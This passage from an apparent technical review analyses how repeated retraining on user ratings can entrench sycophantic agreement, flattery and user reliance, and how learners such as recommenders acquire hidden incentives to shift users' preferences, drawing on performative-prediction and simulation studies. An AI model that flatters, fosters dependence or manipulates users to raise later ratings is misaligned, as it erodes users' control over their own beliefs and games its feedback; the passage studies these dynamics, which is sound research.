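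If $q$ starts at 0.45, $p$ and $q$ fall instead of rising, reaching 0.278 and 0.393 after four rounds. Users still tend to like what they get, but now this makes them keener on criticism. If $q$ starts at exactly 0.5, neither value changes.

A behaviour that is already common can grow even if users initially disfavour it. Suppose the assistant learned from imitation to agree 90% of the time ($p = 0.9$), while users slightly prefer criticism ($q = 0.45$). The first round reduces $p$ to 0.881. But because nearly all the answers users received were agreeable, $q$ rises to 0.536 over the same round, so users now slightly prefer agreement. In the next two rounds $p$ climbs to 0.895 and then 0.929. If users' preferences had stayed fixed, $p$ would have fallen to 0.832 after three rounds.

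Here the change in users reverses the direction of learning, even though training never credits behaviour in one conversation for reward in another. In each round, training strengthens a behaviour only if it has an immediate advantage, but one model can change users in a way that gives the behaviour that advantage when the developer trains the next model.

The example depends on two further assumptions. The first is that each round starts from the previous round's model, so the increases add up. If the developer instead restarted from the original weights each time and trained only on the latest ratings, the first example would stay at about 0.550 with or without user shift. The second is that preferences move 20% of the way in each round. If they moved 1% of the way, the two runs would differ by only about 0.002 after four rounds.

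### Whether the overlap would be luck

One could object that this mechanism needs a coincidence, since there is no obvious reason why the behaviours that please people should also be the ones that change them.

If what earns a behaviour its rating were unrelated to how it later changes users, training would still strengthen some behaviours that change people, because it strengthens whatever pleases them. But the changes would go in no particular direction, and there would be no general reason to expect users to develop a taste for the behaviours that training had strengthened. This is a good objection to the claim that every popular behaviour entrenches itself. It is weaker for agreement, flattery and reliance, because in each case what earns the rating could plausibly also cause the later change.

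A user enjoys being told she is right, and an assistant's agreement may also make her surer of her view. She is then likely to rate a later correction lower. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters favour agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the prompt writer's mistaken belief. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer, as happens with thumbs-up data. If they are right, users favour agreement more than contractors do when rating answers, and users are also the people whose confidence the agreement may have raised.

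The effect of flattery is less clear. Praise is pleasant now and may make a plain answer seem cold next month, but people also learn to discount praise from someone who praises everything. Flattering users now could therefore raise or lower flattery's advantage later, and the effect may well differ from one user to another.

Rewarding a model for doing users' work can make them more reliant on it, because they get less practice doing the work themselves. A student with an essay due tomorrow will probably rate a finished draft above a lesson in how to write one. After a term of finished drafts, she has had less practice at writing, so she needs the next draft more. Her ratings will then favour finished drafts even more strongly, though her underlying taste has not changed.

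Some evidence suggests that ratings can favour behaviour of this general kind. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users sometimes gave favourable ratings to conversations with "disempowerment potential", roughly a risk that the user ends up less in charge of her own beliefs and choices. The researchers also sampled several answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used a preference model (another name for a reward model) to select the best. The model sometimes selected an answer with this potential over one without it, but it favoured such answers less strongly than raw user feedback would suggest. This may be because it had also learned to favour honest and harmless answers. The test prompts were synthetic and did not represent ordinary use. More importantly, a conversation with the potential to change a user may not change her, so these results are evidence that such behaviour can be rewarded,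 not that it shifts users.

In other cases, there is little reason to expect behaviour that earns reward to also change users. A correct unit conversion pleases the user but barely changes them. If a program checks the answer, as with code that must pass tests, a change in users' tastes cannot alter the reward, although it can still alter what they ask for. Manipulation that irritates people before it wins them over has a negative covariance with reward, and manipulation that the model never tries has zero covariance with it. Behaviour that both earns reward and changes users can also be benign. A clear explanation may earn a high rating today and make the user better at spotting a bad one next month, so later models would be trained on more discerning feedback.

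## Mathematical models of repeated retraining

With more rounds, the numbers in the four-round example might settle, run to an extreme or swing back and forth. The outcome depends on how strongly people respond to the model, what else the developer trains on, and whether each round starts from the latest model or the original one. Researchers have worked out the long-run behaviour of several such loops, mostly for systems much simpler than an assistant.

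### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced the standard framework. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, when a bank expects a customer to default and charges her more interest, it makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters. The distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the data that people produce while model $\theta$ is in use. Write $\mathrm{Loss}(\theta, \theta')$ for the average loss of model $\theta$ on the data $\mathcal{D}(\theta')$ that model $\theta'$ induces. (For an assistant, loss is reward with the sign reversed.) Retraining, which the paper calls repeated risk minimisation, fits each new model to the data that its predecessor induced:

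$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{Loss}(\theta, \theta_t)$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it does best on the data that it induces itself:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{Loss}(\theta, \theta)$$

The retraining step minimises the loss with the data held fixed at $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$. The optimum is defined by a minimisation in which changing $\theta$ also changes the data, so a model can achieve a lower loss by shifting the data in a favourable direction.

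The paper illustrates the difference with a coin whose bias partly depends on the forecast. A feature $x$ is either 1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, and the loss is the squared error. Retraining gives $\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$, which converges to $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$, while the optimum is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$.

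With $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$, retraining from $\theta = 0$ produces 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. When $x = 1$, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal model, with $\theta = 1/3$, forecasts 83% when the true figure is 77%. It still has the lower average loss (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. If a developer deployed the optimal model and then retrained, $\theta$ would fall to 0.267, most of the way back to 0.25, because the exaggeration is just an error on fixed data and retraining corrects it.

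Retraining stops where the "reward now" part of the previous section's derivative is zero, whatever the value of the part that comes from changes in users. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develops algorithms that directly minimise a model's loss on the data that the model itself induces. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) mentions worst cases in which the stable model has the highest such loss of any model.

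That gap is a defect worth closing in a forecaster, but it's less clear whether it should be closed in an assistant. An algorithm that closed it would train the assistant on its effect on later ratings. This would create a cross-episode incentive, which could help users, as in the clickbait example, or harm them. But a stable assistant may still be harmful, because stability only means that it suits its current users, who may be very different from the users it started with.

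### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* proves that retraining converges under three conditions. The loss must be smooth, so that its slope changes gradually as the parameters and the data change. It must also be strongly convex, which means that, plotted against the parameters, it forms a bowl with at least some minimum curvature everywhere. And similar models must induce similar data:

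$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if each were a pile of earth. $L$ is the fastest rate at which the loss's slope can change, and $m$ is the loss's minimum curvature. If $\varepsilon L/m < 1$, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point, at a linear rate, meaning that each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon L/m$. When the loss curves more sharply, retraining can still converge even if people respond more strongly to the model. If the loss also changes only gradually with the data, the stable and optimal models are close together.

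If the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Farina and Perdomo repeat an example in which the model is a single number between 0 and 1. The data point is 0 whenever the model is above ½ and 1 otherwise, and the loss is the squared difference between the model and the data point. With each retraining, the model alternates between 0 and 1 forever. An assistant's users would behave like this if they wanted criticism from any version that mostly agreed with them, and agreement from any version that mostly criticised them.

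The alternation disappears if the developer trains on all the data so far, because the average of many alternating zeros and ones approaches ½. Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind for any "no-regret" learning method, one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer deploys each model such a method produces, then picks among them at random, the mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single replacement would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture induced. The proof requires no assumptions about how people respond, and a version of the result holds when the data depend on the whole history of models.

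Users remember earlier versions of an assistant, so the data they produce can depend on past deployments as well as the current one. The original framework assumes that deploying the same model twice induces the same data both times. Under that assumption, a year of an assistant agreeing with users could not affect the data collected after the developer switched to a blunter version.

However, the result for history-dependent data is weaker than the word "stable" suggests. A sequence of models counts as stable if no fixed model would have done better on the same data, even if users' tastes drifted in one direction for the whole period. The methods that the paper shows to have no regret also require convex losses, which large neural networks generally don't have.

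### Iterated RLHF in this framework

In an appendix to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) argue that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction. The reward model corresponds to $\theta$. A developer optimises a policy against it, and the policy generates new responses that become the data for the next reward model. A reward model is performatively stable if the developer would get the same one back after optimising a policy against it, collecting judgements on that policy's responses and refitting. The policy could not exploit such a reward model, because the reward model would remain accurate on whatever responses it led to.

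Wolf and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not guarantee linear convergence here, because the sensitivity condition generally fails. In reinforcement learning, a small change in the reward model can produce a large change in the best policy.

The penalty toward the reference model determines how far a change in reward moves the trained model. With penalty weight $\tau$, the exact solution of the RLHF objective moves the log-odds between two responses by $1/\tau$ for each point of difference in their rewards. Wolf and colleagues used a weight of 0.0001 in their experiments, so a shift of 0.001 in the reward gap would move the log-odds by 10. If the two responses were equally likely before, one would now be chosen over the other more than 99.99% of the time. A real optimiser takes a limited number of small steps and would move less, but a penalty this light does little to stop small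 changes in reward from causing large changes in the model.

Strong convexity is doubtful too. Developers train reward models on comparisons using the log loss, which Farina and Perdomo note isn't strongly convex without a further penalty. But the theorem's conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so iterated RLHF may still converge when it violates them.

The appendix also doesn't include people in the retraining loop. The simulated judge is a larger reward model that never changes, so the data change only because the responses do. To cover user shift, the distribution map would have to include how people judge the responses, and its sensitivity would then depend on people as well as on the optimiser.

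### Preferences that drift toward the model's output

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let both the generative model and its users' preferences change. The model generates $K$ candidates, a user picks one, and the developer fits the next model to the picks. Meanwhile, the users' preferences drift toward what the model produces.

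For most of the analysis there are finitely many kinds of output, such as writing styles, and the model is a distribution $p_t$ over them. Each kind $x$ has a feature vector $\varphi(x)$ of length 1. The users share one preference vector $w_t$ of length at most 1, and the reward of $x$ is the inner product $r_t(x) = \langle w_t, \varphi(x)\rangle$, which is high when the features point in the direction that users like. A user chooses candidate $x_k$ with probability

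$$\frac{e^{\kappa r_t(x_k)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{\kappa r_t(x_j)}}$$

$\kappa$ sets how strongly choices depend on rewards. With two candidates, the choice formula is the same as the comparison formula that reward models use, apart from the scale.

The two update equations are

$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) + \eta\,p_t(x)\,H_t(x)$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-b)\,w_t + b\,\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$$

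A share $\eta$ of each round's training data consists of user-chosen outputs, and the rest is reference data from a fixed distribution $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, such as real photographs. Users' choices multiply the frequency of $x$ by $H_t(x)$. As $K$ grows, $H_t(x)$ approaches $e^{\kappa r_t(x)}$ divided by its average over the model's output. In the second equation, $\bar\varphi(p_{t+1})$ is the average feature vector of the new model's output, and preferences move a fraction $b$ of the way toward it each round.

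The four-round example is a special case with two kinds of answer, agreeable and critical, whose features do not overlap. It has unlimited candidates, $\kappa = 2$, $b = 0.2$ and no reference data.

Without reference data ($\eta = 1$), retraining leaves a distribution unchanged only if every kind of output in it earns the same reward. A distribution with only one kind of output meets this condition. Wei and colleagues show that every kind has such an equilibrium, in which users' preferences exactly match that kind's features. An even mixture can also be an equilibrium, as when $q$ started at exactly 0.5 in the earlier example, but a slight lead for either kind moves the distribution away from it.

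Their lock-in theorem says when the loop ends at a particular kind $x_i$. Users' preferences must start close to the features of $x_i$, no other kind may share those features, and the share of all other kinds must start below a threshold $\varepsilon_i$. Then

$$1 - p_t(x_i) \le \left(\frac{\lambda_K}{1-\varepsilon_i}\right)^{t}\big(1-p_0(x_i)\big)$$

where $\lambda_K$, a number below 1, bounds how far the odds of any rival kind shrink in one round of choosing. The theorem's conditions keep the whole fraction below 1, so the rivals die out geometrically.

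Wei and colleagues summarise this as an initial advantage that eventually dominates, but the theorem applies only when that advantage is very large. Suppose features do not overlap and $\kappa = 5$, the value in their main experiments. With unlimited candidates, $x_i$ must already make up at least 87.5% of the model's output. With two candidates, the number developers usually use when collecting preferences, it must make up more than 99.99%. The theorem therefore proves only that a near-monopoly sustains itself, although in the two-answer example a small lead does grow into one.

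Earlier work by Ferbach and colleagues, as Wei and colleagues describe it, studied the same loop with fixed preferences and found that users' choices act as a hidden form of preference optimisation. Outputs can therefore narrow even if users don't shift, because repeatedly refitting the model to their choices will make the kind of output they like best crowd out the rest. If preferences drift, which kind wins depends on the model's initial habits as well as on what users liked at the start. In the earlier example, users slightly preferred criticism at first but came to prefer agreement because the assistant agreed 90% of the time.

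**With reference data.** If the share of user-chosen data is small enough, the loop has one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point. The precise condition is $\eta(L_p + 2L_w) < 1$, with

$$L_p = 2e^{2\kappa}\big(2+e^{2\kappa}\big), \qquad L_w = 2\kappa e^{4\kappa}$$

These constants bound how far one round of choosing can magnify a difference between two models or between two sets of preferences. They grow very fast with $\kappa$: at $\kappa = 1$ the condition allows only about 0.3% of examples to be user-chosen, and at $\kappa = 5$ it allows fewer than one in ten billion. The researchers say that the constants are worst cases and that larger shares can work in practice.

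The two-answer example can show how pessimistic they are. Suppose the reference data are half agreeable and half critical, and everything else is as before. Solving the equations for the long run gives these shares of agreeable answers:

| Reference data in each round | If 55% of users prefer agreement at first | If 45% of users prefer agreement at first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 88% | 12% |
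| 40% | 71% | 29% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |

In this case a single equilibrium requires $\eta(1+\kappa/2) \le 1$, so reference data must make up at least half of each round at $\kappa = 2$ and at least 71% at $\kappa = 5$. This condition is far milder than the theorem's, but a developer would still have to keep collecting a lot of data. Smaller amounts prevent total collapse, but the outcome still depends on where users started.

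### Twenty rounds of aeroplanes

Wei and colleagues tested the equations by retraining generative models, with a formula in place of the users. The main experiment used an image generator already trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Each round, the generator produced 10,000 images, the choice formula selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on a 5,000-image mix of selected images and reference data. A separate classifier supplied the features, so the simulated preference favored some classes over others. The settings were $\kappa = 5$, $b = 0.01$ and unlimited candidates.

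With no reference data and an initial preference for aeroplanes alone, the share of aeroplanes in the output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With an initial preference for cats, the output shifted to cats instead. When 90% of each training set consisted of real images spread evenly over the classes, the output was nearly even across classes under either initial preference.

Much of that last result follows from the proportions of the training data. If nine tenths of the data are evenly spread across the image classes, a generator that reproduces its training data can't make more than 19% of its images aeroplanes, whatever users choose. The run with half reference data is more informative. Its ceiling is 55%, and aeroplanes settled at around 50%, so users' choices raised the share of aeroplanes almost as far as possible.

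The researchers repeated the experiment with a second kind of image generator and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on AG News, a set of news texts in four categories. GPT-2 generated 5,000 texts a round, and the formula selected half of them. When the initial preference was for sports, over 90% of GPT-2's output was about sports by the tenth round. An initial preference for science and technology likewise shifted the output toward that category. GPT-2 fitted the theory less well than the image generators did. Its output fluctuated from round to round, and the mix of categories was uneven even when it trained only on balanced reference texts.

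Real training also increased the share of aeroplanes much more slowly than the equations predict. At $\kappa = 5$, the predicted share rises from 10% to about 94% in a single round, but the second image generator had reached only 58–59% after ten rounds, in three runs with different random seeds. At $\kappa = 1$, the predicted share still passes 90% within five rounds, but in the experiment the classes stayed close to balanced. Slight or weakly expressed preferences may therefore matter less in practice than the equations predict, at least over 20 rounds.

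Drifting preferences probably contributed very little to the narrowing in these runs. With $b = 0.01$, preferences can move at most 18% of the way toward the model's output in 20 rounds, and the simulated users wanted only aeroplanes from the first round. Wei and colleagues write that the concentration came from the mix of training data rather than from changes in preference. When they raised $b$ to 0.3, the concentration slowed down. The model's early output was still varied, so exposure to it diluted the users' taste for aeroplanes. Exposure strengthened that taste again only later, once aeroplanes were common.

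The experiments mostly show how strongly selection acts when users have a clear initial preference. No run fixed preferences at $b = 0$, which would be the fixed-user comparison, but the run with nearly fixed preferences produced the strongest lock-in.

Wei and colleagues also ask how to choose reference data that preserves rare kinds of output at the lowest cost. For images, the target was for frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. Evenly spread reference data missed the target for all four at a cost of 41,000 units and met it at 65,600. A mixture weighted toward the four classes met it at 44,043. For GPT-2, the weighted mixture raised the share of world news from about 12% to 14%, short of the 15% target.

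### A part of the signal that the model cannot move

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) is more reassuring. It shows that if some part of what people respond to does not depend on the model, retraining can recover that part even when the model's own influence is much stronger.

His example is a video platform. The model predicts a watch time $f(x)$ for each video $x$. The platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the predictions partly fulfil themselves. The average watch time is

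$$\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f(x)$$

where $f^*$ is the stable signal, for instance the quality of the video, $\alpha$ is its strength and $\beta$ is the strength of the model's own influence. ($\beta$ has nothing to do with the optimisation strength in earlier sections.) Each round, the developer picks the prediction $a$ that minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\delta a^2$ on large predictions. If the average watch time is $y$, the best choice is $a = y/(1+\delta)$. This gives the update

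$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

Each round multiplies the distance from the fixed point $\alpha f^*/(1+\delta-\beta)$ by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges whenever $|\beta| < 1+\delta$. A developer can ensure convergence for positive feedback of any strength by choosing a large enough penalty.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1.5$, the model's influence is 15 times as strong as the signal. Starting from a prediction of zero, the model predicts the following multiples of $f^*$ over successive rounds of retraining.

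| Round | No penalty ($\delta = 0$) | With penalty ($\delta = 1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 11.3 | 0.19 |
| 20 | 665 | 0.20 |

Without the penalty, the predictions diverge because each round multiplies the existing error by 1.5. The penalty makes them settle at $0.2f^*$, and any bias in the first model shrinks by a quarter each round.

The penalised model ranks the videos by quality, as Hardt emphasises, but it still influences people. At the fixed point the average watch time is $0.1f^* + 1.5 \times 0.2f^* = 0.4f^*$, and three quarters of it comes from the model's own predictions.

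The ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every item. Hardt also treats the case where $\beta$ varies, in which the fixed point may not point in the direction of $f^*$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criticism has a quality of 1 and agreement 0.8, but agreement changes people more, with $\beta = 1.5$ against 0.5 for criticism. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta = 1$, the prediction for criticism settles at 0.07 and that for agreement at 0.16. Agreement ranks higher because it does more to create the response that the model then measures. Raising the penalty $\delta$ above 4.5 would put criticism first again. One would expect such uneven feedback if some behaviours shift users and others do not.

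### Why the two results differ

Wei and colleagues find that retraining on users' choices alone can end in a near-monopoly that depends on the starting point, whereas Hardt finds that the starting point stops mattering as retraining continues. Their assumptions differ in three ways, each of which affects the outcome.

In Hardt's paper, users keep part of their original preferences because the term $\alpha f^*$ enters every round. In the other paper, preferences drift all the way to the model's average output if that average stays the same for long enough, so nothing remains of what users originally liked, and only the reference data come from outside the loop.

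The second difference is how choices enter training. Hardt's model estimates a score for each item, and estimating it again on the same data gives the same score. A generator that refits to users' choices multiplies the share of whatever they prefer each round, so its output narrows even if their preferences stay fixed.

Hardt also applies his argument to language models that train on their own text, a case that isolates the effect of users' choices. If a share $\lambda$ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest from a fixed real source, the gap between the model and that source is multiplied by $\lambda$ each round. The model therefore converges to the source with any constant share of real data, even 1%. This is the first of the two update equations above with $\kappa = 0$, meaning that users pick at random. Once users pick by preference and their preferences drift,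 at least half the data must be real in the two-answer example. Keeping old data slows the recovery. If a developer never discards model-written text and a tenth of each round's additions are real, the total number of rounds must grow roughly a thousandfold to halve the gap.

Third, Hardt's convergence depends on the penalty whenever $\beta$ is above 1. At $\delta = 0$ and $\beta = 1.5$, his equation also amplifies whatever it starts with. A first model below $-0.2f^*$ would diverge in the wrong direction and end up ranking the worst videos highest. In both papers, strong feedback with nothing to limit it makes the outcome depend on the starting point.

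### What the penalty in RLHF does

RLHF has a penalty, but it measures distance from a reference model, so its effect over many rounds depends on which model that is. Let $u_t$ be how far training has moved the log-odds of an agreeable answer away from the original model. Suppose the reward gap between agreement and criticism is $s + c\,u_t$, where $s$ is users' own taste and $c$ is how much they come to like what they get. If the developer always measures the penalty from the original model, solving the objective exactly gives

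$$u_{t+1} = \frac{s + c\,u_t}{\tau}$$

This is Hardt's update with the penalty weight $\tau$ in place of $1+\delta$. It settles if $\tau$ is greater than $c$. If the developer instead measures the penalty from the latest model, the movement accumulates:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \frac{s + c\,u_t}{\tau}$$

Now each round multiplies the existing movement by $1 + c/\tau$, which exceeds 1 for every positive $c$. A heavier penalty slows the process but can't stop it. Both versions occur in practice. Wolf and colleagues compare restarting each round from the same supervised model with continuing from the latest policy. When a round starts partway toward the latest policy, they measure the penalty from that starting point.

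A fixed reference does not rule out lock-in either. The linear rule for $c$ can't hold forever, since no more than 100% of users can prefer agreement. In the two-answer example, where preferences drift all the way to what the assistant provides, a fixed and evenly balanced reference leads back to an even split if the penalty weight is at least 0.5. At a weight of one third, whichever answer users leaned toward at first ends up with 93% of the output, and at 0.2 it gets 99%. (The earlier four-round example has a weight of exactly 0.5. This is why it hardly moved when each round restarted from the original weights.)

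The reference model also differs from a stable signal because it preserves the habits of an earlier assistant, not the tastes of earlier users. If that assistant already agreed with users too much, the penalty keeps later versions near the same level of agreement. A stable signal would have to come from something that no version of the model can change, such as whether a program runs. Ratings of tone or tact may not contain such a signal, and if they do, it may not be equally strong for everyone.

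### What the equations assume about people

All of these results assume the direction of user shift. In Wei and colleagues' model, exposure always makes people like a thing more, but people also tire of things. Hardt's equation can represent this with a negative $\beta$. The model then overshoots in alternating directions and settles only if the feedback is weaker than $1+\delta$. Neither version fits well when some users come to like agreement more while others tire of it. Wei and colleagues sketch a model with several groups of users, each with its own preferences, but leave its long-run behaviour for later work.

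A single preference vector also can't distinguish users who leave from users who change their minds. The setup leaves out persuasion within a conversation, because reading the candidate responses doesn't change the preferences users apply when choosing among them. It also omits friends, newspapers and rival assistants, which might provide a stable signal if they remain independent of the assistant, or strengthen the drift if they pass on its tendencies.

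Almost every practical conclusion depends on how fast preferences drift. With monthly retraining, preferences take nearly six years (69 rounds) to move halfway toward a constant output at $b = 0.01$, but only about three months at $b = 0.2$. Wei and colleagues chose their rates for simulation and did not estimate them from people.

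## Simulations of recommenders and simple learners

In a simulation, the researcher programs both the users and the learner, so she can let users respond to the learner without crediting the learner for their response. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2022, and all concern very simple systems, either small recommenders or, in one case, a policy that consists of a single number. They are weak evidence about current language models, but they can separate a system's incentive to shift users from its effect on them, which is hard to do with a deployed assistant.

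### Two tests for a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues built two tests in which a learner can improve its future data only by doing worse now. In the first, it predicts two random numbers at each step to minimise the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner's prediction for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current loss and reduces the next loss by $\sigma^2$, the first number's variance. If $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25, a learner that counted future losses would predict just over 0.5.

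The second test is the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

The policy is one number that sets the probability of defecting, and the discount factor is zero. In the prediction test too, ordinary learners almost never chose the option that made their immediate results worse.

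A learner can pass these tests and still change its future data. An appendix varies the immediate effect of cooperating, which is −½ in the table. If it is +½, a learner that maximizes only its immediate reward will cooperate, and each time it does, it raises its next reward by one point. An assistant is in the same position if its agreement pleases users now and makes them easier to please later.

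### How selection can reveal the incentive

The results changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At fixed intervals, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. It normally also makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each learner still updates on present reward alone, yet large populations often learned to cooperate, or to make the bad prediction. This was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

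The method compares learners by their reward on the interval's last step. With a long interval, a learner that has defected throughout gets −½ on that step, while one that has cooperated throughout gets 0, so the method copies the cooperator.

Cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step, which this explanation does not cover. Krueger and colleagues give an example with five learners that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector gets ½, the highest reward, so the method copies it over another learner. The copy also gets ½ on the next step, because the learner it replaced had cooperated. After that, both defectors get −½ while the cooperators get 0, and if the replacement rule continues, cooperators take over again within a few steps. Selection favors cooperators here because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too.

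Q-learning with a discount of zero can fail for a similar reason, without any population. This method keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the previous move were cooperation as often as defection, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −½ for cooperating, so the learner would defect. But when defecting has the higher estimate, the learner defects several times in a row, and every defection after the first earns −½. The estimate for defecting then falls until it matches the estimate for cooperating. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

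This failure looks less common in the appendix. It occurred in ten of 30 runs, and only when the researchers started the learner in the cooperative state with an artificial memory of a bad defection. Without that start, Q-learning always learned to defect. Once established, though, the cooperation persisted in runs of 50,000 steps.

In both cases, the premise that no credit passes between steps no longer holds, although nobody changed the reward or the discount. A developer would likewise favour a version of an assistant that had made its users easier to please if they ran several versions for a month each and kept the one with the highest approval in its final week.

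Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which gives each learner its own copy of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the competitor that enters that copy next, so cooperating no longer helps the learner survive selection. Swapping brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most settings and prevented the Q-learning failure entirely. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

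### Drift under an ordinary news recommender

The third experiment by Krueger and colleagues simulates a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one type of article in the top position, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

The user type's interest in the top article's topic then rises by a fixed amount, after which the program rescales the type's interests to keep their overall size the same. The type's loyalty to the site also changes in proportion to its interest in that article. A type with one more point of loyalty than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be the next visitor. Since only types that visit can gain loyalty, an early lead tends to grow.

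The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training at an interval of ten steps. Users' interests and the mix of users drifted even with the ordinary recommender, and the mix typically collapsed to a single type within a few hundred steps. Population-based training made predictions more accurate sooner, but it also sped up both kinds of drift and increased the total change in interests.

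The ordinary recommender is the more relevant case for whether users can shift without an incentive. It updated only on its error in predicting the current click, so it was not rewarded for making later users more predictable. But Krueger and colleagues stress that the drift occurs "by construction", because they programmed users to become more interested in whatever they see. The run illustrates an effect without an incentive, but it is not evidence that real readers respond this way. The experiment tests whether selection adds to the drift.

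Population-based training increased user shift only for fairly accurate recommenders. At accuracies below about 60%, learners trained with it caused less shift than ordinary ones at the same accuracy. The researchers suggest that only strong performers can pick up on the incentive. Timing may also explain part of this result, because learners with population-based training reached any given accuracy sooner, so their users had had less time to drift.

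Context swapping did not work well here. The 20 copies of the site start with the same users but develop differently, so a recommender swapped into another copy gets users with different interests. Swapping made no clear difference to the drift when population-based training was used, and mainly slowed learning when it wasn't. Even perfect swapping would not have removed the ordinary recommender's drift, because that drift did not come from an incentive.

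### Recommenders that pick what users like now

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) shows more clearly how much the choice of recommender matters. It compares five recommenders in a simulation with the same kind of user. Each recommender shows her five items at a time. If she clicks on an item, her interest in it changes by a small step, and if she ignores it, her interest changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The step differs between items, and for about half of them it is negative, so she loses interest in those items when she clicks on them.

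The researchers measured how far her interests had moved over 5,000 rounds, averaged over 30 runs. From fastest drift to slowest, the recommenders were:

1. one that always shows the items whose appeal grows fastest with clicks, which maximises clicks in the long run;
2. one that knows her current interests exactly and shows her favourites;
3. Thompson sampling, which learns from clicks and tries items in proportion to how likely they are to be best;
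4. an upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which also learns from clicks but gives extra weight to items it has rarely shown;
5. one that picks at random.

Only the first recommender accounts for how clicks will change the user, but the second, third and fourth soon narrowed both their recommendations and her strongest interests to the same five items that the first would choose. When a recommender shows a user what she likes now, the items she comes to like fastest become her favorites, and it then shows them more often. In this simulation, planning ahead made her interests shift faster but did not change where they ended up.

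The user also drifted faster under the recommender that knew her interests exactly than under those that had to learn them. She drifted slowly even with random recommendations, so some of the drift under the other recommenders would have happened anyway.

A later mathematical analysis, *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025), reaches a similar conclusion for a recommender that wrongly treats users' preferences as fixed. It models a user's preferences as a point that moves toward each recommended item, by smaller amounts over time. The recommender estimates this point from the user's ratings. A parameter $a$ sets how strongly it favours items the user seems to like. At $a = 0$ it picks at random, and at high values it nearly always picks the apparent favourite.

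In the long run the recommender's estimate matches her preferences, even though its assumption was false. But these are her preferences after all the recommendations, and they may be far from the ones she started with. A developer who checked the recommender's predictions would find them accurate and might conclude that it had simply learned what she likes.

The user's final preferences depend on $a$. With random recommendations, every user's preferences converge to the average of all the items, whatever she liked at first. With a very high $a$, they settle on a single item. For two items with nothing in common, solving the paper's equation puts the change at $a = 2$. Below that, the user ends up liking both equally. At $a = 3$, about 93% of the weight ends up on one item, usually the one she leaned toward at the start.

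### What the programmed users decide

In all these simulations, the researchers chose how users respond, and that choice determines whether drift is possible. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a user's interest in an item will eventually move arbitrarily far from its starting point if the system keeps showing the item. Real people may have tastes that pull them back, like the stable signal in Hardt's model of retraining, which could slow or stop the drift. Jiang and colleagues note that studies of actual recommenders disagree about how much these systems narrow what people see and believe.

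Simulations can still show what would follow from a given assumption about users. If people come to like what they see, for example, a learner that gets no credit for changing them can move them a long way, and researchers can measure how much further a learner that does get such credit would move them. A simulation can also refute a general claim, such as the claim that cutting off credit for later steps is enough to keep users as they are. It cannot show how fast real people change, because the researcher sets that rate.

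### Measuring shift with and without credit for later steps

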